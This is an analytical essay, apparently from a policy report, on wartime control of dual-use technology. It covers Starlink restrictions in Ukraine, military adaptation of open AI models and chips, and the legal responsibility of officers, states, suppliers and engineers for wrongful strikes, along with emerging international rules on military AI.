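SpaceX first restricted Starlink by location. In September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, according to a Reuters investigation reported in the Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) says that surveillance drones lost their connection and that long-range artillery units, which used Starlink to help them aim, struggled.

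Musk also said he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea, because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He added that the company had not deactivated anything there (Fortune, 2023). Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting off an existing one, because troops have not yet planned an operation around the new coverage.

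SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink to be "weaponized" and had worked to restrict its military use (Fortune, 2023). By then Ukrainian troops were using Starlink to locate the enemy and direct long-range artillery, and they had no good alternative.

### Cutting off the Russians

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian troops used it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes reports from 2024 that terminals came through third countries and were registered to front men. By the end of 2025 Russian forces were attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. In late January 2026 a Russian drone flew past the windows of Ukraine's government offices in Kyiv, and officials asked Elon Musk to block Russian use of Starlink, according to Babel.

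SpaceX first imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals. They lost their connection above roughly 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. The limit cut off fast drones and kept soldiers in trenches online, but by itself it couldn't distinguish Russian drones from Ukrainian ones.

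The next measure, a whitelist, could separate approved Starlink terminals from others. Ukraine registers the approved terminals and SpaceX disconnects the rest. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* explains that civilians register at a public service centre and soldiers through DELTA, a military computer system. This divides control between the government, which knows who its users are, and SpaceX, which can enforce the list.

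The block on 1 February appears to have worked quickly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian assaults had declined in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). That source had an interest in reporting success, but TWZ found that both sides described serious effects.

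The whitelist did not stop Russian drones from using other networks. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* points to 4G modems and stolen SIM cards, which connect a drone through ordinary mobile phone masts.

### Who slowed Ukraine's drones?

In October 2026 the restrictions affected Ukraine. On the morning of 14 October, its forces reported problems with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, that slowed their drones and disrupted some missions. Relations between Presidents Trump and Zelensky were in crisis at the time.

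Accounts of who gave the order conflict. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) sets out three versions. Musk said that American authorities own and control Starshield. Reuters' sources said the order came from the White House, though one senior official said it did not come from the president. Axios' sources insisted that the administration had nothing to do with it. A few days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk, and The Wall Street Journal also reported that he had given the order.

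Musk then changed his explanation. After full speed returned on Saturday 24 October, he wrote, "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He said SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. Enforcing terms is a form of control, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement. The reports about Musk and the White House could both be right if an official asked for the limit and Musk ordered it, but nobody has published evidence of such a request.

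Zelensky reported another limit on 12 November, of 161 kilometres per hour along the whole front and over occupied territory. He said Russian jet-powered drones had got through because Ukrainian interceptors could not fly fast enough to catch them. SpaceX replied, "This is false," and said nothing had changed, according to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026).

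Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, wrote on X that a Ukrainian unit had described the same limit. He told Altman that some of the unit's strike drones had to fly more slowly than they could, and that the Russians were intercepting more of them. A drone takes 30 minutes to cover 100 kilometres at 200 kilometres per hour and 37 minutes at 161, which gives the defenders seven more minutes to hit it. The limit is a bigger problem for an interceptor, which may never reach a target that flies faster than it does.

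Records of the speeds at which terminals lost their connection could show whether there was a speed limit, but not who ordered it or why. Some Ukrainians suspected an attempt to make them give up territory because American negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin at the time, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

### Should a company have this power in a war?

Berger makes a good case for letting companies intervene. Governments seldom restrain their own intelligence agencies in wartime, and courts tend to defer to them, so the company that runs the computers may be the only outsider able to stop an abusive programme. Heavy criticism for failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 also gave the Israeli unit a strong incentive to collect more intelligence.

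His argument fits Microsoft's decision better than SpaceX's. Microsoft acted after an investigation, under a published rule against a particular practice, and gave the Israeli ministry a chance to respond. A speed limit over an entire front also stops interceptors that are protecting cities, whether or not any Ukrainian unit has broken the law. The February whitelist was much easier to justify, because SpaceX was stopping unauthorised use at the request of the country under attack.

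Musk can reasonably object to his company helping with attacks he thinks will widen the war, but this means an elected president has to ask a businessman for permission to use a weapon in a particular place. In the summer of 2026 Zelensky asked Trump and other American officials to help persuade Musk to let Ukraine guide strikes inside Russia with Starlink (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026). Ukraine wanted it partly for attacks on ballistic missile launchers. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said he had made little progress with Musk (The Irish Times, 2026). Three sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* said Musk was still against it.

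Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the government a say in such decisions, but warns that it might act hastily. After October, that looks like a partial remedy at best, because the public still doesn't know whether the government was already involved. A supplier could at least publish its conditions for a cut-off before a war starts, warn the user before applying them, and name the person who can give the order. Ukrainian commanders could then plan around a limit, even if they thought it was wrong.

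### Code that nobody can recall

Joseph Redmon had none of these choices once he released the code for YOLO ("You Only Look Once") into the public domain, where anyone could copy, change or sell it. He had led the development of YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. Earlier detectors examined many parts of an image separately. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video.

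He already had doubts in 2018, when he ended his paper on the third version, written with Ali Farhadi, by asking what people would do with such detectors. He also noted in passing that the US Navy's research office was paying for some of his work. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had given up computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy.

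Two months later other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO, and companies and universities have produced many more since. Redmon's decision ended his own work on it and may have influenced colleagues, but it could not remove existing copies. Researchers in several countries have published versions trained to find tanks and other military vehicles in aerial pictures. These papers prove that YOLO is easy to adapt for this purpose, but not that an army has used a given version in combat.

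Meta's licence for its open Llama language models banned military use. In November 2024, however, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of the models to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta objected that the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to disable the copy. Days later, Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

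A year later Reuters described Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers that showed growing military interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system built on it had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records existed. Armed forces rarely disclose which model helped produce a target list, so outsiders know more about military experiments with open models than about their use in strikes.

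Publishing a detector also has benefits that a hosted service can't offer. Independent researchers can test the software for errors, and a small country can use it without asking a foreign company. These benefits depend on the builder having no control over the copies, so the builder would lose them by reserving the right to turn the software off.

### How ordinary chips reach Russian missiles

A chip is even harder to track than a program, because the company that made it often never learns who bought it. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies, including Texas Instruments, which developed the Paveway bomb. Only about 80 of the 450 were under American export controls.

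Many of these chips do simple jobs, such as storing data, regulating power or converting a sensor's signal into numbers. The same part may work in a washing machine or a cruise missile. A manufacturer sells a large batch to a distributor, which divides it among many customers. One customer may be a trading company in Hong Kong or Turkey that resells the chips to another trader, who ships them to Russia. The manufacturer's records end with the distributor, and the distributor's end with the first trader.

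End-use checks fail at the same point. A seller asks the buyer what the chips are for and compares the buyer's name with a list of banned companies. A trader who buys the chips can lie, or can give a true answer that becomes false after the next sale. If the authorities ban the trader, the people behind it can register a new company.

The quantities are also tiny. In an invented example, if a missile needs 50 foreign chips, 1,000 missiles need 50,000, which might fit in a few boxes. For a manufacturer that sells ten billion chips a year, that is one chip in every 200,000, so a rise in sales is unlikely to reveal the buyer. Export controls can still make the chips more expensive and slower to obtain, and investigators who trace serial numbers can shut down particular supply routes.

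The smuggled Starlink terminals also passed through third countries, but SpaceX could disable them after they reached the front because every terminal has to connect to its network. The maker of a cheap chip inside a missile has no such connection to it. Building a remote lock into every such chip would cost far more than most of them are worth, and no customer would want a foreign company to be able to shut down its washing machines or ambulances. Chipmakers are left with checking their distributors, and Ukrainian victims have sued some chipmakers, alleging that they did not do enough.

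### Who else could use the switch?

A switch that can stop an army from misusing a tool can also leave soldiers who are using it properly without it. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a related danger, that AI models might fail in the middle of an operation. If Zelensky's account is right, a limit on a working product has already let enemy drones through in Ukraine.

The builder may not remain the only one who can control the software. Hackers could steal the credentials that authorise a shutdown, a government could order the builder to use them, or the builder's new owner could have different views about the war. Software that stops unless the builder renews its licence every month has another weakness, because an enemy could disable it by blocking the renewal message, without breaking into it.

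Engineers can reduce these risks, but each safeguard weakens the supplier's control to some degree. Requiring both the supplier and the customer's government to approve a shutdown protects soldiers from a hacker or an impulsive executive, but it also prevents the supplier from using a shutdown against that government. A 30-day delay before a shutdown gives an army time to find a replacement and an abusive agency time to move its data.

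How much a shutdown hurts depends on the user's alternatives. Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud provider in mind within days. Ukraine is developing its own satellite network, but Altman notes that even Ukrainian officials acknowledge it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. A shutdown therefore barely inconvenienced a well-equipped intelligence agency, but it can leave a country under invasion with interceptors that are too slow.

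## Who is legally answerable when a strike goes wrong?

Whether anyone must answer to the people hurt by a strike depends on the kind of law they turn to. Criminal law punishes individuals and usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. Under the law of state responsibility, a state is answerable for its own breaches of international law, often without proof that anyone meant harm. In a civil suit, victims ask a court for money.

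| Who | Legal test | What the other side must prove about the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who approves the strike | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessness |
| Commander | The same crime, or failing to stop subordinates' crimes | For subordinates' crimes, that the commander knew or should have known |
| Attacking state | Breach of the law of armed conflict | Often nothing, since carelessness in checking a target can be enough |
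| State that helps | Aiding another state's wrongful act | Knowledge of the circumstances, and perhaps intent to help |
| Supplier | Complicity in a crime, or negligence | For complicity, knowledge of the crime; for negligence, that the harm was foreseeable |
| Engineer | Complicity in a crime | Knowledge of the crime, plus real influence over it |

### Officers and commanders

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who approves a recommended target, honestly believing the man is a fighter, lacks that intent. Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is also a crime, but a commander who trusted a low estimate of that harm would not have known this.

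The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo. Recklessness was enough, so a person who saw the risk of hitting civilians and accepted it could be guilty. The difference matters for a tool with a known error rate. Suppose staff tell a commander that one name in ten on a list is wrong, and the commander approves strikes on 1,000 people from it. The commander can expect to attack about 100 civilians without knowing which ones. A prosecutor could argue that the commander accepted the risk. The defence would answer that the commander thought each person was 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the protocol does not specify how much doubt is required.

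Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known their forces were committing. The "should have known" standard applies to a careless commander only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and software is not a subordinate. If the analyst who passed on a wrong name made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

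Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, insist that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use. Commanders do have this duty, but they can breach it without committing a crime.

### What a commander must check

The duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff who set up a tool as well as the officer who approves its output. Wolf argues that it applies at every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular person. Otherwise, careless work at one stage could undo careful work at another. In one of his examples, staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly so high for their own safety that they mistake a civilian factory for it and bomb that instead.

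A commander who relies on a tool first needs to know what share of its recommendations are wrong. Suppose a more complex checking process would halve the errors but delay the operation by a day. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the delay would keep 100 civilians or civilian objects off the target list, but if only ten are wrong, it would keep off five. The law may require the delay in the first case and not in the second, because precautions need only be feasible. A commander who never measured the error rate would therefore find it hard to argue that a further check was not worth the delay. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, Wolf thinks that using the tool at all may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

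Wolf also separates two jobs a human reviewer can do. One is to ask whether a recommendation seems right, which depends on judgement, training and rest. The other is to check a fact the software did not use, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly did when they confirmed that a target was male. That check would have removed women from the list, but not male civil defence workers.

The commander also has to consider the data used to train the tool. If most fighters in that data came from one ethnic group and most civilians from another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of membership in an armed group. It will then flag many civilians in a region where they also belong to the first ethnic group. Even a correct name can lead to the wrong person if the military locates people by their phones and the target has given his phone to his brother.

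### Why an honest mistake is seldom a crime

In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz in Afghanistan. An informant had said only insurgents were there. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were present. Germany gave families $5,000 each without accepting liability, and in 2016 its highest civil court rejected a claim for more compensation.

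Dividing the work between agencies makes a conviction even less likely. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal not to investigate. The committee thought neither the aircrew should be held responsible for the target they were given, nor senior leaders for wrong information from another agency. The same reasoning could protect a commander who relied on another agency's data, as American officers reportedly did in Minab.

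There are good reasons not to punish every mistake. Officers have to decide with incomplete information, and if any error could send them to prison, they might refuse lawful strikes that would save other people. But the rule leaves victims to seek compensation from the state, which can owe it even if nobody is guilty of a crime. They then need a court that will hear their claim. Foreign courts normally give a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war, and only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice. American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime.

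Dutch courts have been more open. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled residential complex during fighting in the Afghan district of Chora. The government said the Taliban had been using it to attack NATO forces. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague found that the bombing had breached the rule of distinction, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan*. The government did not appeal and agreed to pay damages. The court decided the case under ordinary Dutch tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so the victims' relatives did not have to prove that any soldier had committed a crime. It used the law of armed conflict to judge whether the state had acted wrongfully, which Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) calls unusual.

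### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State factory for car bombs in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Tens of thousands of kilograms of explosives in its sheds then blew up, according to Jacobin's *The Many Casualties of Precision Warfare*. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* reports at least 85 civilians killed and about 6,000 homes damaged. The foundation, which supports the victims' lawsuit, also gives US Central Command's lower count of 70 dead and 400 damaged buildings.

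Responsibility for the strike was spread across the coalition. The United States led the campaign and supplied the intelligence. A Dutch officer known as the red card holder could refuse a mission on the Netherlands' behalf, and Dutch pilots dropped the bombs. The Dutch state says the collateral damage estimate predicted harm to only one neighbouring building. In January 2025 a Dutch commission of inquiry found that nobody had run simulations or asked experts about secondary explosions before the strike. Nobody had consulted a legal adviser about the decision either, although the government had said otherwise.

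For four years the survivors did not know which country had bombed them. Dutch journalists revealed in 2019 that it was the Netherlands, and victims sued the country in 2022. At the hearing in October 2023, a father told the judges how the explosion had killed his daughter (DutchNews, 2023).

In January 2024 the court in the Hawija case told the Dutch state to support its claim that the military could not have known civilians would be hit. *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that the state said it could not hand over the targeting file or earlier damage estimates because most of the material was classified and held by the United States. Other judges were to decide whether the state could withhold these documents, so the final verdict may be based on an incomplete record. The foundation still lists the case as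 ongoing.

The Hawija claimants have a harder case than the families from Chora, where the dispute was over whether the building was a military objective. Everyone agrees that the factory in Hawija was one, so the claimants must show that the Dutch took too few precautions or should have expected excessive harm. It helps them that a second explosion is easy to foresee at a bomb factory. But the size of that explosion depended on how much explosive was inside, and the evidence of what the planners knew about that may be in American files. PAX argues that in future operations the Netherlands needs full access to the information behind its targets. Without it, a small ally may be unable to prove, even to its own courts, that a strike it carried out was lawful.

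The Dutch government apologised in March 2025 but maintained that the attack was lawful, and a defence minister apologised in Hawija in early 2026. The government has voluntarily compensated the community but not individuals. In June 2026 the new minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused individual payments, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). She feared setting a precedent and thought it would be hard to pay people without being arbitrary, though two parties in her coalition were open to individual payments.

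Compensating individuals is difficult in practice, since records of who lived in the damaged houses may be poor after years of war. That is a less convincing reason not to pay the claimants, whose injuries and losses a court is already examining. A community project can repair a street, but it will not pay for a child's skin grafts or replace a dead parent's income.

### Parts for Israel's F-35s

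A state that supplies weapons used in an unlawful strike can share responsibility for it. Under a rule the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state shares responsibility if it helps another state commit a wrongful act, knows the circumstances, and would break the law by doing the same thing itself. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also intend to help commit the wrongful act. If it must, a government that sells aircraft parts to please an ally will rarely be responsible, even if it knows how the ally uses them.

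Export law applies earlier and requires less proof. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows the arms would be used to commit certain crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. Even without such knowledge, the state must refuse an export if there is an "overriding risk" of serious violations that it cannot reduce. European Union rules require refusal if there is a "clear risk". An exporter can therefore break these rules before anyone has proved that a particular strike was unlawful.

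Dutch campaigners tested this in court over parts for the F-35 fighter. The United States owns the parts, but a warehouse in the Netherlands distributes them to several countries, including Israel, under an open-ended licence from 2016. After the war in Gaza began, the minister for foreign trade reviewed the licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued in December 2023. They lost at first because the court thought judges should give the minister wide discretion, as JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024) recounts.

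On 12 February 2024 the Dutch appeals court found a clear risk of serious violations and gave the government seven days to stop deliveries of F-35 parts to Israel. The government complied but appealed, arguing that foreign policy was for the state to decide (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024). It had also argued that Israel would get the parts from the United States anyway. This is a serious point about what a ban achieves, but it is a weak defence under a rule based only on risk, and every supplier of a replaceable part could make the same argument.

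On 3 October 2025, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned the appeals court's ban, against the recommendation of its independent adviser. It held that judges should not assess the risk themselves. But it ordered the minister to assess it within six weeks, and any refusal to apply the clear-risk test could be challenged in court. The court also held that a minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change but does not have to. This creates an awkward incentive not to reassess licences, because doing so exposes ministers to greater legal risk.

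The government kept Israel off the licence. In a letter of 14 November, published in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), it said that the month-old ceasefire in Gaza was too recent to judge and promised another review within six months. It had written to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the previous month that wider foreign-policy interests could play no part in the new test. The minister had weighed such interests in the first review in 2023.

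Members of parliament asked to see the assessment as well as its result. In answers published on berthub.eu, the government replied that it was open about the results of its export policy. The next review was due by mid-May 2026. In September the trade minister was still answering questions about a Dutch ship that had reportedly carried arms or parts to Israel (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen naar aanleiding van een bericht*). No decision to resume direct deliveries had come to light by early December.

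According to the November letter, the court's order does not cover exports to other countries, so even if the ban stays, a part can still go from the Netherlands to the United States and end up in an Israeli jet. Lieber Institute's *Dutch District Court Judgment on Military Support to and Trade with Israel* (2024) describes a claim by campaigners for a blanket ban on military transfers and cooperation, which the court in The Hague dismissed. The F-35 case got further because it concerned one licence and a specific legal test.

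### When a seller becomes an accomplice

The International Criminal Court can try a company's managers but not the company, while many national courts can convict both. Under the usual test, people are complicit if they know about a crime and give practical help that has a substantial effect on it. The Rome Statute is stricter in one respect, because it requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

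The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in ink and textiles, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Dutch courts convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. The judges found that he knew Iraq was making mustard gas and would use it, which was enough to convict him even if he did not share Saddam's aims. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. His final sentence, in 2009, was sixteen and a half years.

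A company that sells target-selection software can point to a lawful use at the time of the sale, which is attacking military objectives. Its legal position gets worse if credible evidence shows that the customer is systematically using the tool against civilians and the company keeps updating it. Suppliers therefore have a reason not to find out how customers use their tools. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Microsoft had promised not to open customers' files. Both arrangements have legitimate purposes, but they also make it harder to prove what a supplier knew. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the benefit of avoiding the evidence.

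The Ukrainian victims who sued American chipmakers in Texas in December 2025 chose negligence, which is easier to prove. They allege that Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics ignored signs that resellers were passing chips to Russia for missiles and drones. The plaintiffs have to show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a foreseeable injury, but not that anyone there knew about a planned attack.

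The plaintiffs will find causation the hardest element to prove. They need to link a chip in a particular weapon to a sale that the company should have stopped, then persuade a court that Russia's decision to fire at civilians did not break the chain of causation. The claim is probably stronger against a distributor than against a manufacturer, since the distributor deals with the resellers. It would be stronger still if investigators had traced chips in wreckage to a reseller, warned the company, and then found more of its chips arriving by the same route.

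### The shields around American contractors

Companies that work for the US military have legal defences that ordinary manufacturers lack. The Supreme Court created one in 1988, in a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not escape through the hatch. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The Court reasoned that a jury should not overrule a design the government chose. This defence fits a custom-built bomb better than a commercial AI model, for which the government may have approved few design details.

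Another defence comes from the rule that protects the government from suits over combat. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had collected the radar data and displayed it to the crew. A Navy investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Families sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, alleging design defects. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992, reasoning that neither the military nor its weapons makers owed a duty of care to people the military directed force against.

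Judges may also refuse to hear a case if deciding it would require them to second-guess military judgement. A family suing over a death in a strike on a target recommended by software would face this problem, because to decide whether the software caused the death, a court would have to ask why the commander accepted the recommendation.

These defences don't always succeed. In November 2024, after 16 years of litigation, a federal jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over its interrogators' role in abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. But the case concerned what the company's own employees had done to prisoners, which is much easier to separate from a commander's decision than an entry in a software tool's ranked list of targets.

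### The engineer's share

In 1946, a British military court tried three men from a German firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide that the SS used to murder people in concentration camps. The court sentenced the owner and his deputy to death because they had known what the gas was for. It acquitted the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had said that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply.

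By that reasoning, a programmer who improves a vehicle detector is very unlikely to be an accomplice to an unlawful strike, because the programmer usually knows nothing about the strike and has no say in who receives the software. An engineer who sits with a targeting cell is more exposed. If officers ask for a lower threshold, and the engineer supplies it knowing that they mean to attack the civilians it will add as targets, the engineer has both knowledge and influence. A senior engineer who can stop a delivery is also closer to the firm's owner than to Drosihn.

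### Does responsibility disappear?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. He thought it unfair to blame their makers in the usual way, because the makers can't fully predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly be blamed, and that punishing the machine makes no sense.

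A target-selection tool doesn't fit this argument well, because a person approves each strike and can ask how often the tool is wrong. The better version of the worry is about how many people are involved. Suppose a strike kills a family after the analyst trusted the software, the supplier trusted the data, the agency that kept the data expected someone else to check it, and the commander trusted them all. If each of them made an honest mistake, a court may convict nobody, even though their mistakes together caused the deaths.

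That gap in criminal law is older than AI and existed when planners targeted the wrong building in Belgrade. Tools can widen it by making carelessness look reasonable. An analyst who relied on approved software to compare two photographs has an excuse that one who never compared them lacks. Military law can still punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime, for example as dereliction of duty. Some of these cases therefore go unpunished because commanders choose not to bring charges.

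The attacking state is usually legally responsible, but that responsibility usually goes unenforced. The families in Chora won without identifying a guilty soldier. The families of the people on the Iranian airliner lost in American courts, but Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. In both cases the victims had a way to bring a claim against a state. People in Hawija have one too, but the evidence is classified and an ally holds much of it. Most victims of air strikes have no court that will hear them and no government willing to take up their case.

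The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons as "war torts", whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. The idea suits target-selection tools at least as well, since the state chooses the tool, the threshold and the time allowed for review. It would not help much if the state could keep its files secret. Assaad and Dorsey want engineers to make these systems explainable and open to audit from the start. A claimant could then ask what the screen showed, how long the officer looked at it, and whether anyone had dismissed a warning.

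## What rules have governments set?

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever software helped choose the target. Governments have also begun to write rules for military AI, but much of that work concerns autonomous weapons. It often does not cover tools such as Maven and Lavender, because a person approves each strike.

| Rule | Does it cover tools that only recommend targets? | Is it binding? |
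|---|---|---|
| Weapon reviews under Additional Protocol I | Disputed | Yes, for states in the treaty |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | No | Undecided |
| 2026 summit declaration on military AI | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | No, if the purpose is exclusively military | Yes |
| British directive on AI in defence | Yes | Yes, inside the defence ministry |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | Yes, inside the Pentagon |
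| US defence bills for 2027 | Yes | Not yet law |

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but has had its own policy of legal reviews since 1974.

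Lawyers disagree about whether a program that produces a list of targets needs such a review. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only things that do damage, which includes bombs but not digital maps. On a broader reading, "means or method" includes the equipment and procedures an army uses to decide whom to attack. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better. For example, reviewers could discover that a model uses ethnicity as a sign of membership in an armed group, before any officer relies on it.

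Updates are harder to deal with. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. A missile may change every few years, but Palantir added new checks to Maven within months of the Minab strike, and Maven's users can choose which recognition programs to run. Lawyers could not fully review every small change, but if they reviewed none, their approval would soon apply to software that nobody uses any more.

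A state could require a new review whenever a change significantly alters what the tool recommends. This rule would also cover changes to the tool's settings. Lowering a threshold, for example, can put many more civilians on a target list without any change to the code.

### What happened in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. The draft definition in *Rolling text* (2025), by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A treaty based on this definition would not cover Maven, because a person intervenes before the attack.

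The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how member states weakened the text over five days at a review conference in November. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates were discussing an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 both were gone. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

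The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding (Nzuzi Esengo, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted a large majority in favour, though Nzuzi Esengo notes that the 98 include states merely open to negotiating. Under the consensus rule, a single objection is enough to block the majority. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) renewed its call for binding rules.

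The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia is right that the law applies, but the duties of distinction and precautions don't specify how long an officer must look at a target or what records to keep. Two armies can therefore follow very different procedures and both claim to comply.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one without the objectors. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. Their absence might also weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons.

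Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that limits adopted only by Western states make strategic sense only if paired with international commitments that others can verify. Otherwise those states accept a disadvantage without achieving the wider humanitarian benefit. Verification would be difficult because an operator can change a threshold seconds after inspectors leave, whereas missiles can be counted. The argument is strongest for rules that slow an army down and weaker for a rule that keeps target records up to date, because accurate records also help an army hit a military base rather than waste a missile on the school next door.

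### A declaration, an exemption and the British approach

Governments have agreed more easily on principles that cover all military AI, because these are not binding. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on responsible military AI. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. China did not sign. The United States, whose war with Iran began about three weeks later, did not sign either, although it had endorsed the documents from the first two summits.

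The European Union's binding AI Act does not apply to systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A program that recognises people in drone video may therefore face strict requirements when a police force buys it and none under the Act when an army does. If a company sells the program for both police and military use, the program has to comply, but the army's use remains exempt.

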